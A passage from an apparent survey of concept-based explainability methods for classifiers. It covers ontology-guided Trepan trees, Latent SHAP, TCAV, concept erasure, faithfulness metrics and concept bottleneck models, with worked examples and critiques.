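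They demonstrate this on records of 306 patients who had surgery for breast cancer between 1958 and 1970. A classifier predicts that a 30-year-old with one affected lymph node, who had her operation in 1964, will survive for at least five years. The explanation is that she belongs to the "Silent Generation", people born between about 1925 and 1941. The corresponding concept for patients who died within five years is the older "G.I. Generation".

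This explanation is arguably worse than the features it replaces. "She is 30 years old" is shorter, more precise and easier to relate to survival than the name of a generation. The method also takes its concepts from other patients, so they may not be true of this patient. One of the concepts it found for survivors was "no positive axillary nodes", but she has one positive node. The method left that concept out of her explanation only because it was also typical of patients who died.

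### Steering a surrogate tree

A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of questions, such as "Is the applicant married?", and people can follow a path through it by hand. An algorithm called Trepan builds such a tree as a surrogate for a neural network or any other classifier:

1. Run the classifier on the training examples and record its outputs.
2. Go to the branch of the tree that has the most potential for improvement. Generate extra examples that meet its conditions and run the classifier on them too, so that deep branches don't run short of data.
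3. Calculate how well each feature would separate the classes in this branch, and split the branch on the best one.
4. Repeat from step 2 until every branch contains almost only one class or the tree reaches a size limit.

Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, change only step 3. Trepan chooses the feature with the highest information gain:

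gain(X) = H(S) − Σ |Sⱼ| / |S| × H(Sⱼ)

S is the set of examples in the branch, and Sⱼ is the subset with the j-th value of feature X. H is the entropy, which measures how mixed the classes are. With two classes, it is 1 for an even mixture and 0 if all examples are in the same class, so a feature that separates an even mixture perfectly has a gain of 1.

The new algorithm, Trepan Reloaded, reduces the gain of features whose concepts are specific. It first calculates an information content, which here depends on the ontology's structure and not on how often a term occurs:

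IC(X) = 1 − log(number of subconcepts of X) / log(number of all concepts)

adjusted gain(X) = (1 − IC(X)) × gain(X)

The subconcepts of X include X itself and an empty concept that logicians place below all others. In a small loan ontology with 13 concepts, "LoanApplicant" has 2 subconcepts, which gives an IC of 0.73. "Entity", which covers almost everything, has 12 and an IC of 0.03. (Confalonieri and colleagues print 0.04, but their formula gives 0.03.)

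To see how this can change a tree, suppose that a branch could be split on either of two features:

| Feature's IC | Gain | Adjusted gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 × 0.30 = 0.08 |
| 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.97 × 0.20 = 0.19 |

Trepan would choose the first feature, because it better separates the classifier's outputs. Trepan Reloaded chooses the second.

The adjustment is based on the assumption that people find general concepts easier to understand. That may be true of "gender" compared with some technical category, but the formula gives the most preference to "Entity", and testing whether an applicant is an entity would be uninformative. The right level also depends on the reader. A cardiologist may want a specific term that a patient could not follow. Confalonieri and Guizzardi suggest adjusting the level of generality to the audience, but Trepan Reloaded has no setting for this.

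The IC also depends on how much detail the ontology's author included, which has nothing to do with the classifier or the reader. In the loan ontology, "Gender" has the subconcepts "Male" and "Female", so its count is 4. A concept with no subconcepts has a count of 2. Since log 4 is twice log 2, a feature with a count of 2 needs twice the gain of gender to win a split. If the author had also divided marital status into "married", "single" and "widowed", marital status would have beaten gender at equal gain.

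### Features that can never appear

A feature missing from the ontology gets an adjusted gain of 0. This requires a separate rule, because such a feature has an IC of 0 by definition, and the formula alone would leave its gain unchanged. The feature can therefore never appear in the tree, even if the classifier relies on it more than on any other.

This happened in one of the published examples. Confalonieri and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether a bank would approve a loan, and wrote an ontology of 28 concepts for it. The ontology has no concept for the applicant's credit history or education, so Trepan Reloaded could use neither. Its small tree starts with gender, which is more general than "is married" and "is self-employed". An applicant who reads this tree could easily conclude that the network's decisions depend mainly on gender and not at all on credit history.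 Both conclusions might be wrong, and the first could lead to a complaint of discrimination.

If all the features were learned, the rule would leave the algorithm with nothing to split on, because no ontology contains "image_embedding_973" and every adjusted gain would be 0. Trepan Reloaded chooses among features rather than translating them, so it needs at least some that people can already read.

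Confalonieri and colleagues measured fidelity, the share of test examples on which the tree and the network agree, for the loan network and for another that predicts heart disease:

| | Loan, Trepan | Loan, Reloaded | Heart, Trepan | Heart, Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 92.75% | 92.64% | 89.25% | 88.17% |
| Accuracy of the tree | 82.43% | 80.87% | 86.02% | 82.80% |
| Accuracy of the network | 85.98% | 85.98% | 94.65% | 94.65% |

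Using the ontology lowered fidelity by about one percentage point at most, and in a user study people worked faster and more accurately with the resulting trees. But fidelity only measures how often the tree and the network give the same answer, not whether they give it for the same reasons. If applicants with a poor credit history also tend to differ in other ways, a tree can split on those other differences and still agree with a network that relies on credit history. So a tree with 92.64% fidelity could still leave out the network's most important feature.

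As a simple safeguard, a developer can run Trepan with and without the ontology and compare the trees. The ontology has demoted or excluded any feature that appears only in the ordinary tree. If such a feature is near the top of that tree, the ontology probably needs another concept.

An ontology can also make a surrogate more faithful. Confalonieri and colleagues describe Doctor XAI, a program that explains predictions about a patient's next visit by training a small tree on artificial patients similar to the real one. To create them, it takes real patients with similar diagnoses and removes groups of related diagnoses together. Its explanations can be more faithful than those from artificial patients created without the ontology. The ontology affects which artificial patients the program creates, but any feature can still appear in the tree.

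### Recomputing the scores for readable variables

ReEx translates scores that have already been computed. Computing SHAP scores directly for the readable variables would be better. A face would then get a score for "smiling" instead of thousands of scores for pixels. A heat map that marks the mouth does not show whether the classifier responded to the smile, the lipstick or the open lips.

SHAP is difficult to apply to domain terms because it has to run the classifier on altered inputs. To score "smiling", it needs the output for the same person without the smile, but the classifier accepts only pixels. A program would therefore have to turn the description "not smiling, wearing earrings, arched eyebrows" back into a picture. This requires an invertible transformation between the features and the readable variables. Useful readable variables rarely allow one because they summarise the features,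 so many pictures fit the same description, just as many elevations count as "foothills".

Malach, Meiseles and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Practical Human-Interpretable Explanations*, get by with a transformation that works in one direction only. Their method is called Latent SHAP, and *Latent SHAP* (Bitton, Malach and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, sets out the procedure:

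1. Take a background sample of ordinary inputs and translate each into the readable variables.
2. Create altered inputs by mixing the features of the input with those of the background sample. Run the classifier on them, and translate them as well. This gives a reference list of readable descriptions with known outputs.
3. Create the altered descriptions that SHAP needs by mixing the readable variables in the same way.
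4. Estimate the output for each altered description as a weighted average of the outputs in the reference list, with more weight on similar descriptions.
5. Compute the scores from these estimates as SHAP normally does.

Suppose the list has three entries similar to "not smiling, wearing earrings", with outputs of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The estimate is then 0.67. The classifier never processes a picture matching the altered description, so the scores are faithful only to the extent that similar descriptions get similar outputs. This condition fails if the classifier depends on something the readable variables leave out.

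To test faithfulness, Bitton and colleagues needed a case where the correct scores were known. They used a simple classifier that takes eight numbers and checks whether the first four add up to more than the last four. In place of readable variables, they used principal components, which are weighted sums of the original numbers. Because this transformation is invertible, ordinary SHAP could compute the correct scores for comparison.

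With a background sample of 200, Latent SHAP's scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the correct ones, where 1 means that the scores are in exactly the same proportions. The naive alternative of computing SHAP scores for the original features and then transforming them did very poorly. This result counts against translating scores after computing them in general, although ReEx translates them differently. When Bitton and colleagues added a little random noise to the transformation, Latent SHAP's similarity fell to between 0.78 and 0.9 with a large enough background sample.

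This test was easy because the classifier was linear and the transformation lost no information. Latent SHAP is meant for transformations that do lose information, and the 0.93 result is weak evidence of how well it works for those.

Bitton and colleagues also tried a realistic case, a network that predicts whether people had labelled a celebrity's photograph "attractive". A second network translated each photograph into 39 attributes, such as "smiling", "heavy makeup" and "pointy nose". There were no correct scores to compare with, so they checked whether the scores matched the correlations in the data, and found that they did. For example, heavy makeup correlates with the label "attractive", and it got high scores when present.

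That is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method that only reproduced the correlations would pass the same check. If the network responds to smooth skin, and people with heavy makeup tend to have smooth skin in photographs, the weighted averages will attribute the network's response to makeup. The low-budget film example had the same problem when budget and cast were correlated. The scores also depended on the background sample. For one photograph, "high cheekbones" was the seventh most important attribute with a sample of 50 but was not in the top nine with a sample of 150.

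The second network adds its own errors because it has to recognise the attributes before Latent SHAP can score them. It also has to recognise them in the altered inputs from step 2, which mix pixels from different photographs and probably look unlike any face it was trained on. The journal article extends the method to text and cybersecurity, where it also needs a function to compute the readable variables from the input. That function could be trained for the celebrity photographs only because people had already labelled about 200,000 pictures with every attribute by hand.

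## Finding named concepts inside a trained classifier

Latent SHAP relies on a second network, trained on many hand-labelled photographs, to recognise smiles. But a network that classifies faces may already compute something close to "smiling" while making its decision. If so, a few dozen example pictures could be enough to find it.

An image classifier is usually a neural network made up of layers. The first layer turns the pixels into a list of numbers, each later layer turns the previous list into a new one, and the last layer gives every class a score. The numbers computed before the last layer are called learned features, and their values for a particular picture are called its activations. A single activation often doesn't match anything people have a word for, but a certain combination of activations may go up whenever a picture contains stripes.

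### Concepts as directions

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, find such combinations with example pictures. For the concept "striped" and the class "zebra", their method works as follows:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. In some experiments, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.
2. Run the network on both sets and record the activations in one layer.
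3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations.
4. Take the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the striped side. This is the "concept activation vector".
5. For each zebra picture, calculate how fast the network's "zebra" score rises as the activations move slightly in that direction.
6. Report the share of zebra pictures for which it rises. This is the TCAV score (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors).

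The quantity in step 5 is a directional derivative:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the activations for picture x, h is the function the remaining layers use to turn activations into a "zebra" score, and v is the concept activation vector, scaled to length 1. Baehrens and colleagues also used a gradient, but theirs gave one number per input feature instead of one per concept.

Suppose the layer has only two activations, a and b, and the line 3a + 4b = 10 separates the striped pictures from the random ones. The concept activation vector is then (0.6, 0.8). For four zebra pictures, the calculation might look like this:

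| Zebra picture | Gradient of the "zebra" score | Sensitivity to "striped" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 |
| 2 | (0.5, 1) | 1.1 |
| 3 | (2, −1) | 0.4 |
| 4 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.2 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Each sensitivity is a local explanation of one picture, while the score describes the whole class. The score depends only on their signs, so it would still be 0.75 if the first three sensitivities were each 0.001.

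Any two sets of pictures produce a direction, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time, and keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. This removes meaningless directions. But with 500 runs, even an average of 0.52 can be significant, so a concept can pass the test without being important.

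In two widely used networks, the colour red mattered for "fire engine", stripes for "zebra" and Siberian huskies for "dogsled". Kim and colleagues also checked whether their directions matched the concepts' names by sorting pictures according to how well they fit a direction. When they sorted pictures of stripes by the direction for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because the CEOs in the example pictures wore suits. A direction reflects whatever its example pictures have in common, which may differ from the concept it is named after.

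### From activations to an ontology

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021), in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, use a network's activations to fill in the facts of an ontology. They trained three networks on simple drawings of trains, each to recognise one type of train (A, B or C). Each network learned from 25,000 drawings labelled only with the type, and reached about 99% accuracy. The ontology defines the types in terms of wagons. For example, a freight train has at least two freight wagons, and a train is of type B if it is a passenger train or a long freight train.

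For each concept, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite train a small "mapping network", which takes the main network's activations and outputs whether the picture falls under the concept. It has one to three layers, so it can recognise concepts that no single direction captures. It needs few labelled pictures (800 for training and 200 for validation), and with little data it usually did better than a new network trained on the pixels. A selection procedure then cut the activations each mapping network used to about 5% on average. For the four most readable relevant concepts in each main network, accuracy after this cut was 93% to 99%, and one of them, "war train", needed only 4 of 10,480 activations.

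A reasoner then combines these outputs with the axioms. For one picture, the mapping networks classified the train as both a long train and a freight train. By the axioms, such a train is a long freight train, and every long freight train is of type B. This derivation is the "justification" of the output "type B". De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tested 1,000 pictures for each type. All of a picture's justifications used only correctly recognised concepts for 85.5% of the pictures of type A, 94.2% of type B and 90.6% of type C. At most 3% of the pictures had no justification.

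These percentages measure whether the concepts are true of the train, not whether the network used them. The reasoner proves only that the train belongs to type B according to the ontology. A sufficient explanation over an ontology would require proof that the network puts every long freight train in type B. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite acknowledge this, calling the justifications plausible accounts of how a network might have reached its output and comparing them to people rationalising a choice afterwards.

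The method also has trouble explaining the network's mistakes, which are often what people most want explained. If the network wrongly outputs "type B" and all the mapping networks are right, the reasoner cannot derive "type B", because the picture isn't type B. The reasoner can justify a wrong output only if a mapping network is also wrong. Such a justification could be informative, since both errors may come from the same misleading activations, but the test didn't check this because all its pictures were of the type the network was trained to find.

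The accuracy of the mapping networks may be more informative than the justifications. Concepts that matter for a type were generally the easiest to read from its network, and no mapping network could find wagons with an open roof, which don't matter for any type. One exception was "long train", which could be read from the type C network even though it isn't relevant to type C in the ontology. Most type C trains in the data happen to be long, so the network may have learned to use length as a shortcut.

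### Symptoms of tomato diseases

An ontology can also supply the concepts to test. For *Integrating domain knowledge for enhanced concept model explainability in Plant Disease classification*, Amara, Samuel and König-Ries (2024) wrote one that lists the colours, leaf shapes and symptoms of nine tomato diseases. Their network classifies 18,160 photographs of tomato leaves as healthy or as showing one of these diseases, with a test accuracy of 92%.

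A program generates the example pictures, so nobody has to collect them. For a colour, it produces plain pictures in different shades. For a shape, it keeps only the outline of a diseased leaf. For a symptom, it turns a diseased leaf grey, cuts it into squares and joins four of them at random, which preserves the texture but not the colour or outline. Amara and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept, with pictures of healthy leaves instead of random pictures, and compared the TCAV scores with those of 70 random directions.

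For mosaic virus, the colour yellow scored 0.97 and mosaic patches scored 0.9. For target spot, the disease's typical spots had no significant effect, which may explain why only 70% of the leaves the network put in this class belonged there. For spider mite damage, none of the expected concepts mattered, yet the network found 99% of the damaged leaves and was right about 87% of the leaves it put in this class. Amara and colleagues suspect that the network relies on some bias in the dataset.

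That is possible, but the generated pictures could also explain the result. A plain brown square differs from a photograph of a healthy leaf in many ways besides colour, so the direction for "brown" may partly mean "not a healthy leaf". Such a direction would raise the score of almost any disease. Conversely, four grey squares may lack whatever the network responds to in mite damage. Photographs of healthy leaves tinted brown would test "brown" better, because they would differ from the comparison pictures only in colour.

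### Present but not used

A network can contain a concept without using it. Step 5 of Kim and colleagues' method measures how a direction affects the output, but that direction may represent a different concept, so an effect doesn't prove that the network uses the named one.

Suppose someone trains a network to imitate the film recommender. One of its activations is high for films without a famous cast, and none depends on the budget. If all the low-budget example films lack a famous cast, and all the comparison films have one, the linear classifier in step 3 will separate the two groups by the cast activation. Increasing that activation raises the recommendation score, so "low budget" gets a TCAV score of 1, although the network ignores the budget.

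Better examples would prevent this. If the films in both sets have famous casts equally often and don't differ in their ratings, the linear classifier can do no better than chance, which shows that this layer doesn't contain the budget. But someone has to think of the cast as a possible confusion, and photographs have too many possible confusions to list.

Some methods find the directions first and name them afterwards. In *Why Fake?*, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) extracted 16 directions from a network that detects faked videos of faces. Four of them barely affected the output. One of those four was mostly active on hair, so the network evidently encodes hair even though its output barely depends on it.

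To test the directions, Vanian and colleagues split a picture's activations into a neutral part and an amount for each direction. They then combined the neutral part of one picture with the amounts from another. In 87% of cases, the output matched the output for the picture that supplied the amounts. This figure is less impressive than it looks, because with only two classes many pairs would have agreed anyway. They also corrected 99.8% of the network's mistakes by adding or removing concepts. Still, these tests give much better evidence that the classifier uses the concepts than a mapping network's accuracy does.

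The names are less certain. Vanian and colleagues based them on the pictures that activated each direction most strongly, its effect on the output and its overlap with parts of the face. One direction they linked to the nose scored only 0.19 for overlap with it, where 1 is a perfect match. The names may therefore mislead readers even if the directions are faithful to the network.

### Erasing concepts

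A directional derivative measures the effect of a very small change, so it cannot show whether the classifier would still predict the class without the concept. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) remove concepts from the activations entirely. This lets them define sufficient and contrastive explanations made of concepts instead of input features.

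They also do without example pictures. Kumar (2026) notes in *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* that sets of pictures with labelled concepts are costly and subjective. Canizales and colleagues instead use CLIP, a model that turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers and gives similar lists to a picture and a caption that match. For "harbour", they average CLIP's numbers for captions such as "a photo of a harbour". They then fit one linear formula that translates the classifier's activations into CLIP's numbers and another that translates them back. To erase a concept, a program translates a picture's activations into CLIP's numbers, removes the concept, translates the result back and runs the rest of the classifier on it.

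One of their erasure methods sets the strength of the erased concept to zero, keeps the strengths of the others and otherwise changes as little as possible. Suppose a picture has the numbers (3, 2), "harbour" is the direction (1, 0) and "boat" is (0.6, 0.8). The strength of "boat" is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4. To erase "harbour", the method returns (0, 4.25), which has no "harbour" and still has 3.4 of "boat". Removing only the harbour part would leave (0, 2) and reduce "boat" to 1.6, because the two directions overlap. However, the method more than doubles the second number, and there may be no real picture with numbers like (0, 4.25).

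A set of concepts is sufficient for a picture's class if the class stays the same no matter which other concepts the program erases. For one picture of a ship, "harbour" was sufficient by itself. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that changes the class when the program erases them.

Checking sufficiency directly is impractical because with 300 concepts, ten of them in the set, there are 2²⁹⁰ combinations of the others to erase. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the output away from the original class. Under this assumption, they only need to check whether the class stays the same when every concept outside the set is erased.

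The assumption fails if, for example, "harbour" alone gives "ship" but "harbour" together with "wing" gives "plane". "Harbour" would pass the single check for sufficiency, although restoring "wing" changes the class. Canizales and colleagues tested how often this happens by restoring up to ten random concepts, one at a time, to sets that had passed the check. Depending on the classifier and the group of pictures, the class stayed the same in 52.5% to 99.1% of these further checks. They conclude that sufficiency holds for the great majority of combinations close to the one they checked. The results support this for lakes that one classifier had mistaken for pasture (99.1%), but not for rivers that another had mistaken for crops (52.5%).

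The contrastive explanations don't depend on the assumption. A set is, by definition, a minimal contrastive explanation if erasing it changes the class and erasing any smaller part of it doesn't. A program can check this directly for small sets.

Even if the assumption held everywhere, the guarantee would be much weaker than for a formula over an ontology. It covers only erasures from one picture, so another picture with a harbour could get a different class. Erasure also removes only the concepts in the vocabulary. If the classifier recognises ships by something that has no word in the vocabulary, the class may stay the same even after every concept is erased, which would make the empty set a sufficient explanation. From this, a developer could at least learn that the vocabulary is missing something.

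Canizales and colleagues tried the method on five classifiers of everyday objects, animals and satellite pictures. Pictures of lakes mistaken for pasture had, on average, more than 10,000 sufficient explanations each. For most groups of pictures, however, ten or fewer explanations were enough to cover every picture. The most common explanations also tended to be the same in both halves when Canizales and colleagues split a group in two.

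Some common explanations were bizarre. One for ships consisted of "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea", and one for farmland consisted only of "fairy". Canizales and colleagues suggest that such explanations can expose a classifier's reliance on irrelevant things. They may equally come from the erasure, which can leave a picture with numbers unlike those of any real picture. One of the three erasure methods first rebuilds a picture's numbers from a few concepts. For two of the classifiers, this step often changed the class before the program erased anything, so Canizales and colleagues didn't use the method there. "Sausage" could therefore come from a fault in the classifier or in the explanation, and a developer can't tell which from the explanation alone. To test the classifier without any erasure, the developer could show it pictures of ships with and without sausage-shaped objects.

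### Other examples, other explanations

If the direction for a concept depends on the example pictures, the explanation may too. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* by using two collections of pictures to explain the same classifier, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The collections were ADE20k, with about 20,000 pictures, and Pascal, with about 10,000. In both, people have labelled objects and their parts.

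They first fitted a simple formula that predicts the classifier's output from the labelled concepts. The most important concepts for "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink with ADE20k, but were plaything and road with Pascal. "Dog" was important for "corn field" only with Pascal, where dogs appear in 12% of the pictures, compared with 0.5% in ADE20k.

The next experiment used a method that names individual learned features after the concepts they respond to most. Of 123 learned features, 60 got very different names with the two collections. One was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

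In one experiment, researchers computed two concept activation vectors, each from a different data collection, for each of 32 concepts that were common enough in the data. The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.078, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Both vectors were reasonably good at recognising their concept in their own collection, so poor training doesn't explain the low similarity.

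The TCAV score depends on the concept's direction, and two quite different directions can both separate striped pictures from others. If a second set of striped pictures gave the vector (0.8, −0.6) in the zebra example, the four sensitivities would be −0.4, −0.2, 2.2 and −1.1, and the score would fall from 0.75 to 0.25. Kim and colleagues' significance test doesn't protect against this, because it varies the random pictures and keeps the striped ones the same. Repeating the test with different sets of concept pictures would show how stable a score is.

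Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing concept examples that resemble the classifier's training data. This makes sense because a concept direction computed from Pascal images describes how the network responds to those images. The recommendation is harder to follow when the classifier's training data are secret.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also question whether the classifier could use the concepts. They trained simple classifiers to recognise the concepts from another network's activations and found that many were harder to learn than the scenes they were supposed to explain. "Bathroom", for example, was easier to learn than "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door", all of which appeared in its explanation. If a network recognises bathrooms more reliably than bathtubs, it probably doesn't identify a bathroom by first finding the bathtub. They therefore consider an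 explanation correct only if its concepts are easy to learn.

That is too strong, because a network can combine several unreliable signs into a reliable conclusion, much as a doctor can be fairly sure of a diagnosis from five symptoms that are each doubtful. The result is still a good reason to distrust explanations that rely on one or two hard-to-recognise concepts.

Many of these explanations are also long. One explanation of "bedroom" summed scores for 37 concepts, including 4.2 for a bed, 1.3 for sky and −1.5 for a coffee table. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online to work with explanations of different lengths. Participants recognised an average of 72% of the relevant concepts in a picture when the explanation used 8 concepts, and 57% when it used 32. Most wanted no more than 32 concepts, but existing methods may use hundreds or thousands.

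Participants also predicted the classifier's output. They were right 64.8% of the time with explanations of 8 concepts and 60.0% of the time with example pictures. Individual results varied widely, with standard deviations of 24 and 30 percentage points, and Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that concepts offered little or no advantage. The limit of 32 is a preference, not the point at which people stop understanding, and the drop from 72% to 57% suggests that even shorter explanations would be better.

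### Some concepts are more faithful than others

An explanation with three concepts can be right about one and wrong about the other two. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) examines each concept separately. It tests two systems that look for lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc in photographs of the retina. MedSAM marks regions of the picture, and the other system, a vision-language model, answers questions about the picture in words.

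Their program divides each photograph into about seven regions and blacks out different combinations of them, 50 per photograph. It then checks whether a concept's score changes more when the blacked-out regions contain more of the evidence for that concept. Mollapour and colleagues use the correlation between the two as their measure of faithfulness. The ranges below cover four datasets with ten photographs each:

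| Concept | MedSAM | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions | 0.41 to 0.62 | 0.18 to 0.45 |
| Blood vessels | 0.13 to 0.50 | 0.58 to 0.71 |
| Optic disc | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.17 to 0.38 |

The vision-language model did best on blood vessels in every dataset, and its other correlations were not statistically significant. MedSAM did best on lesions in three of the four datasets. An average over the three concepts would have hidden these differences.

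The experiment uses only forty photographs and a coarse division into seven regions. Vessels may be easier to test than a small lesion because they run across most of the retina, so blacking out almost any region removes some of them. Mollapour and colleagues also test only whether a concept's score responds to the right part of the picture. Neither system assigns a class in this experiment, so a high correlation for "lesion" would not show that a classifier bases its diagnosis on lesions.

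They also added a date or the logo of Britain's National Health Service to the photographs, which should make no difference to any concept. MedSAM's explanations for blood vessels with and without the logo had an overlap of only 0.25 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. This check takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to know where the vessels are, so a hospital could run it on its own photographs.

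### When measures of faithfulness disagree

Correlation is only one way to measure faithfulness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three others:

- Sufficiency: keep only the features in the explanation. The class's score should fall as little as possible.
- Comprehensiveness: remove the features in the explanation. The score should fall as much as possible.
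- Infidelity: change the input and compare the change in the score with the change that the feature attribution predicts. The difference should be small.

They prove that any two of these can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. Their work concerns input features, but the same can happen with concepts. Suppose a classifier gives a picture with a harbour, a boat and the sea a score of 0.90 for "ship", and erasing concepts has these effects:

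| Explanation | Score with only this concept | Score without this concept |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Boat | 0.30 | 0.65 |

"Harbour" is better by sufficiency, because the score falls by 0.30 when only that concept is kept, compared with 0.60 for "boat". "Boat" is better by comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the score by 0.25, compared with 0.10 for "harbour". The two measures disagree because "harbour" preserves more of the score by itself, but "boat" and "sea" can largely make up for its absence.

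Shanklin and colleagues argue that calling an explanation "faithful" doesn't specify what it claims about the classifier, so the choice of measure must depend on the explanation's purpose. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which lists the principal reasons. An applicant who reads "too many recent loans" may take it to mean that the bank would have refused anyone with that many loans, or that it would have approved the application with fewer. Sufficiency is closer to the first reading, and comprehensiveness is closer to the second, which applicants need to be true if they plan to apply again.

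## Classifiers built to decide through named concepts

A developer who searches a trained network for "bone spurs" may find nothing, because its training never required it to represent them. A concept bottleneck model is instead built to predict named concepts first and then compute the class from those predictions. Researchers had built such classifiers for faces and animals by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the idea with modern networks and named it in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020).

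### From picture to concepts to class

The model consists of two functions, ŷ = f(g(x)). For a knee x-ray x, the function g outputs a score for each concept, such as "bone spurs" or "narrow joint space", and f turns these scores into a prediction of how severe the patient's arthritis is. The training examples therefore need labels for the concepts (c) as well as for the class (y). Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training:

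- Independent: train g to predict the concepts from the x-ray, and separately train f to predict the severity from the true concepts.
- Sequential: train g first, then train f on g's predictions.
- Joint: train both at once to minimise L(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L(gⱼ(x), cⱼ), which is the error on the class plus λ times the errors on the concepts.

The number λ sets how much weight the concepts get. At λ = 0, the model would be an ordinary network whose "concepts" need not mean anything.

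Suppose that f is linear and that the model calls a knee "severe" if the total is above 0. With invented numbers, one decision might look like this:

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow joint space | 0.7 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Bone spurs | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Calcification | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Constant | | | −3.0 |
| Total | | | 1.0 |

The last column is a feature attribution in a radiologist's terms. It is exact because f adds up these numbers, so it requires no sampling or surrogate model.

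Suppose a radiologist sees that the apparent bone spur is a flaw in the image. She sets its score to 0, the total falls to −0.8, and the class changes to "not severe". Koh and colleagues call this edit an intervention. It also gives her a contrastive explanation, that the model would not have predicted severe arthritis without the bone spur.

All this explains only f. How g arrived at 0.9 for "bone spurs" is as obscure as the workings of any other neural network.

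### Knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee x-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists had assessed and also use to determine the grade. The other was to identify 200 species in 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 yes/no concepts such as wing colours and beak shapes.

| Model | Knees, error in grade (root mean square) | Birds, wrong species |
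|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce performance on the knee task, where a sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. On the bird task, it lowered accuracy by two to seven percentage points.

The models got about 3% of the bird concepts wrong. Koh and colleagues also tried reading the concepts from the ordinary network's activations with linear classifiers, as in the concept activation vector method, and got 9% wrong. If the important concepts are known in advance, it is better to train the model to predict them.

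A program simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error in the knee grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model improved most when all ten were corrected, since its f had learned from true concepts. A linear f, the easiest to interpret, improved less than a small neural network, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

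The bird results somewhat overstate how well the method works. The original labels were unreliable, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If more than half of the crows were labeled as having black wings, every crow received that label. A corrected concept therefore gives the model information about the species as well as about the bird in the photograph.

When a joint model for the knees had a very small λ, correcting its concepts made its grades slightly worse, which suggested a deeper problem.

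### Concept lists from language models

Labels from radiologists are expensive, and most fields have no such collection. Many newer models therefore take their concepts from a language model and their labels from a model that compares pictures with text. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) ask GPT-3.5 which features matter most for recognising each class, what one commonly sees around it, and which broader categories it belongs to. A program then removes long phrases, near-duplicates and anything too close to a class name. The object detector OWLv2 looks for the remaining concepts in the training pictures. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million pictures in 1,000 classes, this produced 4,751 concepts without manual labelling.

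The saving is large, but the developer loses control over the vocabulary, and some of the words in an explanation are there by chance. When Shi and colleagues generated five lists for the same 100 classes, pairs of lists overlapped by only 0.48 on average, where 1 means identical, even though near-synonyms counted as matches.

The labels are also less reliable than a radiologist's. Shi and colleagues gave the detector 236 pairs of phrases such as "dog jumping to catch a frisbee" and "dog resting beside a frisbee". It ranked the correct phrase higher in 54% of cases, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The detector also searches each picture only for the concepts listed for that picture's class, and the training treats all the others as absent. When people checked a sample of those other concepts that had high scores, they found 73% of them in the picture.

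### Classifying pictures with nonsense words

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts for a 100-class version of ImageNet with random strings such as "yeoxs", and then with words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law. Bottleneck models of a common type still classified over 85% of the images correctly.

The reason is algebraic. These models multiply a network's learned features h by a matrix W₁ to get the concept scores, then multiply those by a matrix W₂ to get the class scores. Since W₂(W₁h) = (W₂W₁)h, a model with enough concepts can match any single matrix from learned features to classes, whatever the concepts are called. The contributions still add up exactly to the class score, as in the knee example, even if one of the concepts is named "jurisprudentes".

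Tapli and colleagues add a non-linear step to g, so that the two matrices no longer merge. With random strings as concepts, accuracy then fell from about 85% to roughly 60%, which they take as evidence that predictions now depend on the concepts. But 60% is still far above the 1% that guessing would give. Presumably pictures of a dog and a boat get slightly different scores even for a string like "yeoxs", and the classifier can combine 2,500 such differences to tell them apart.

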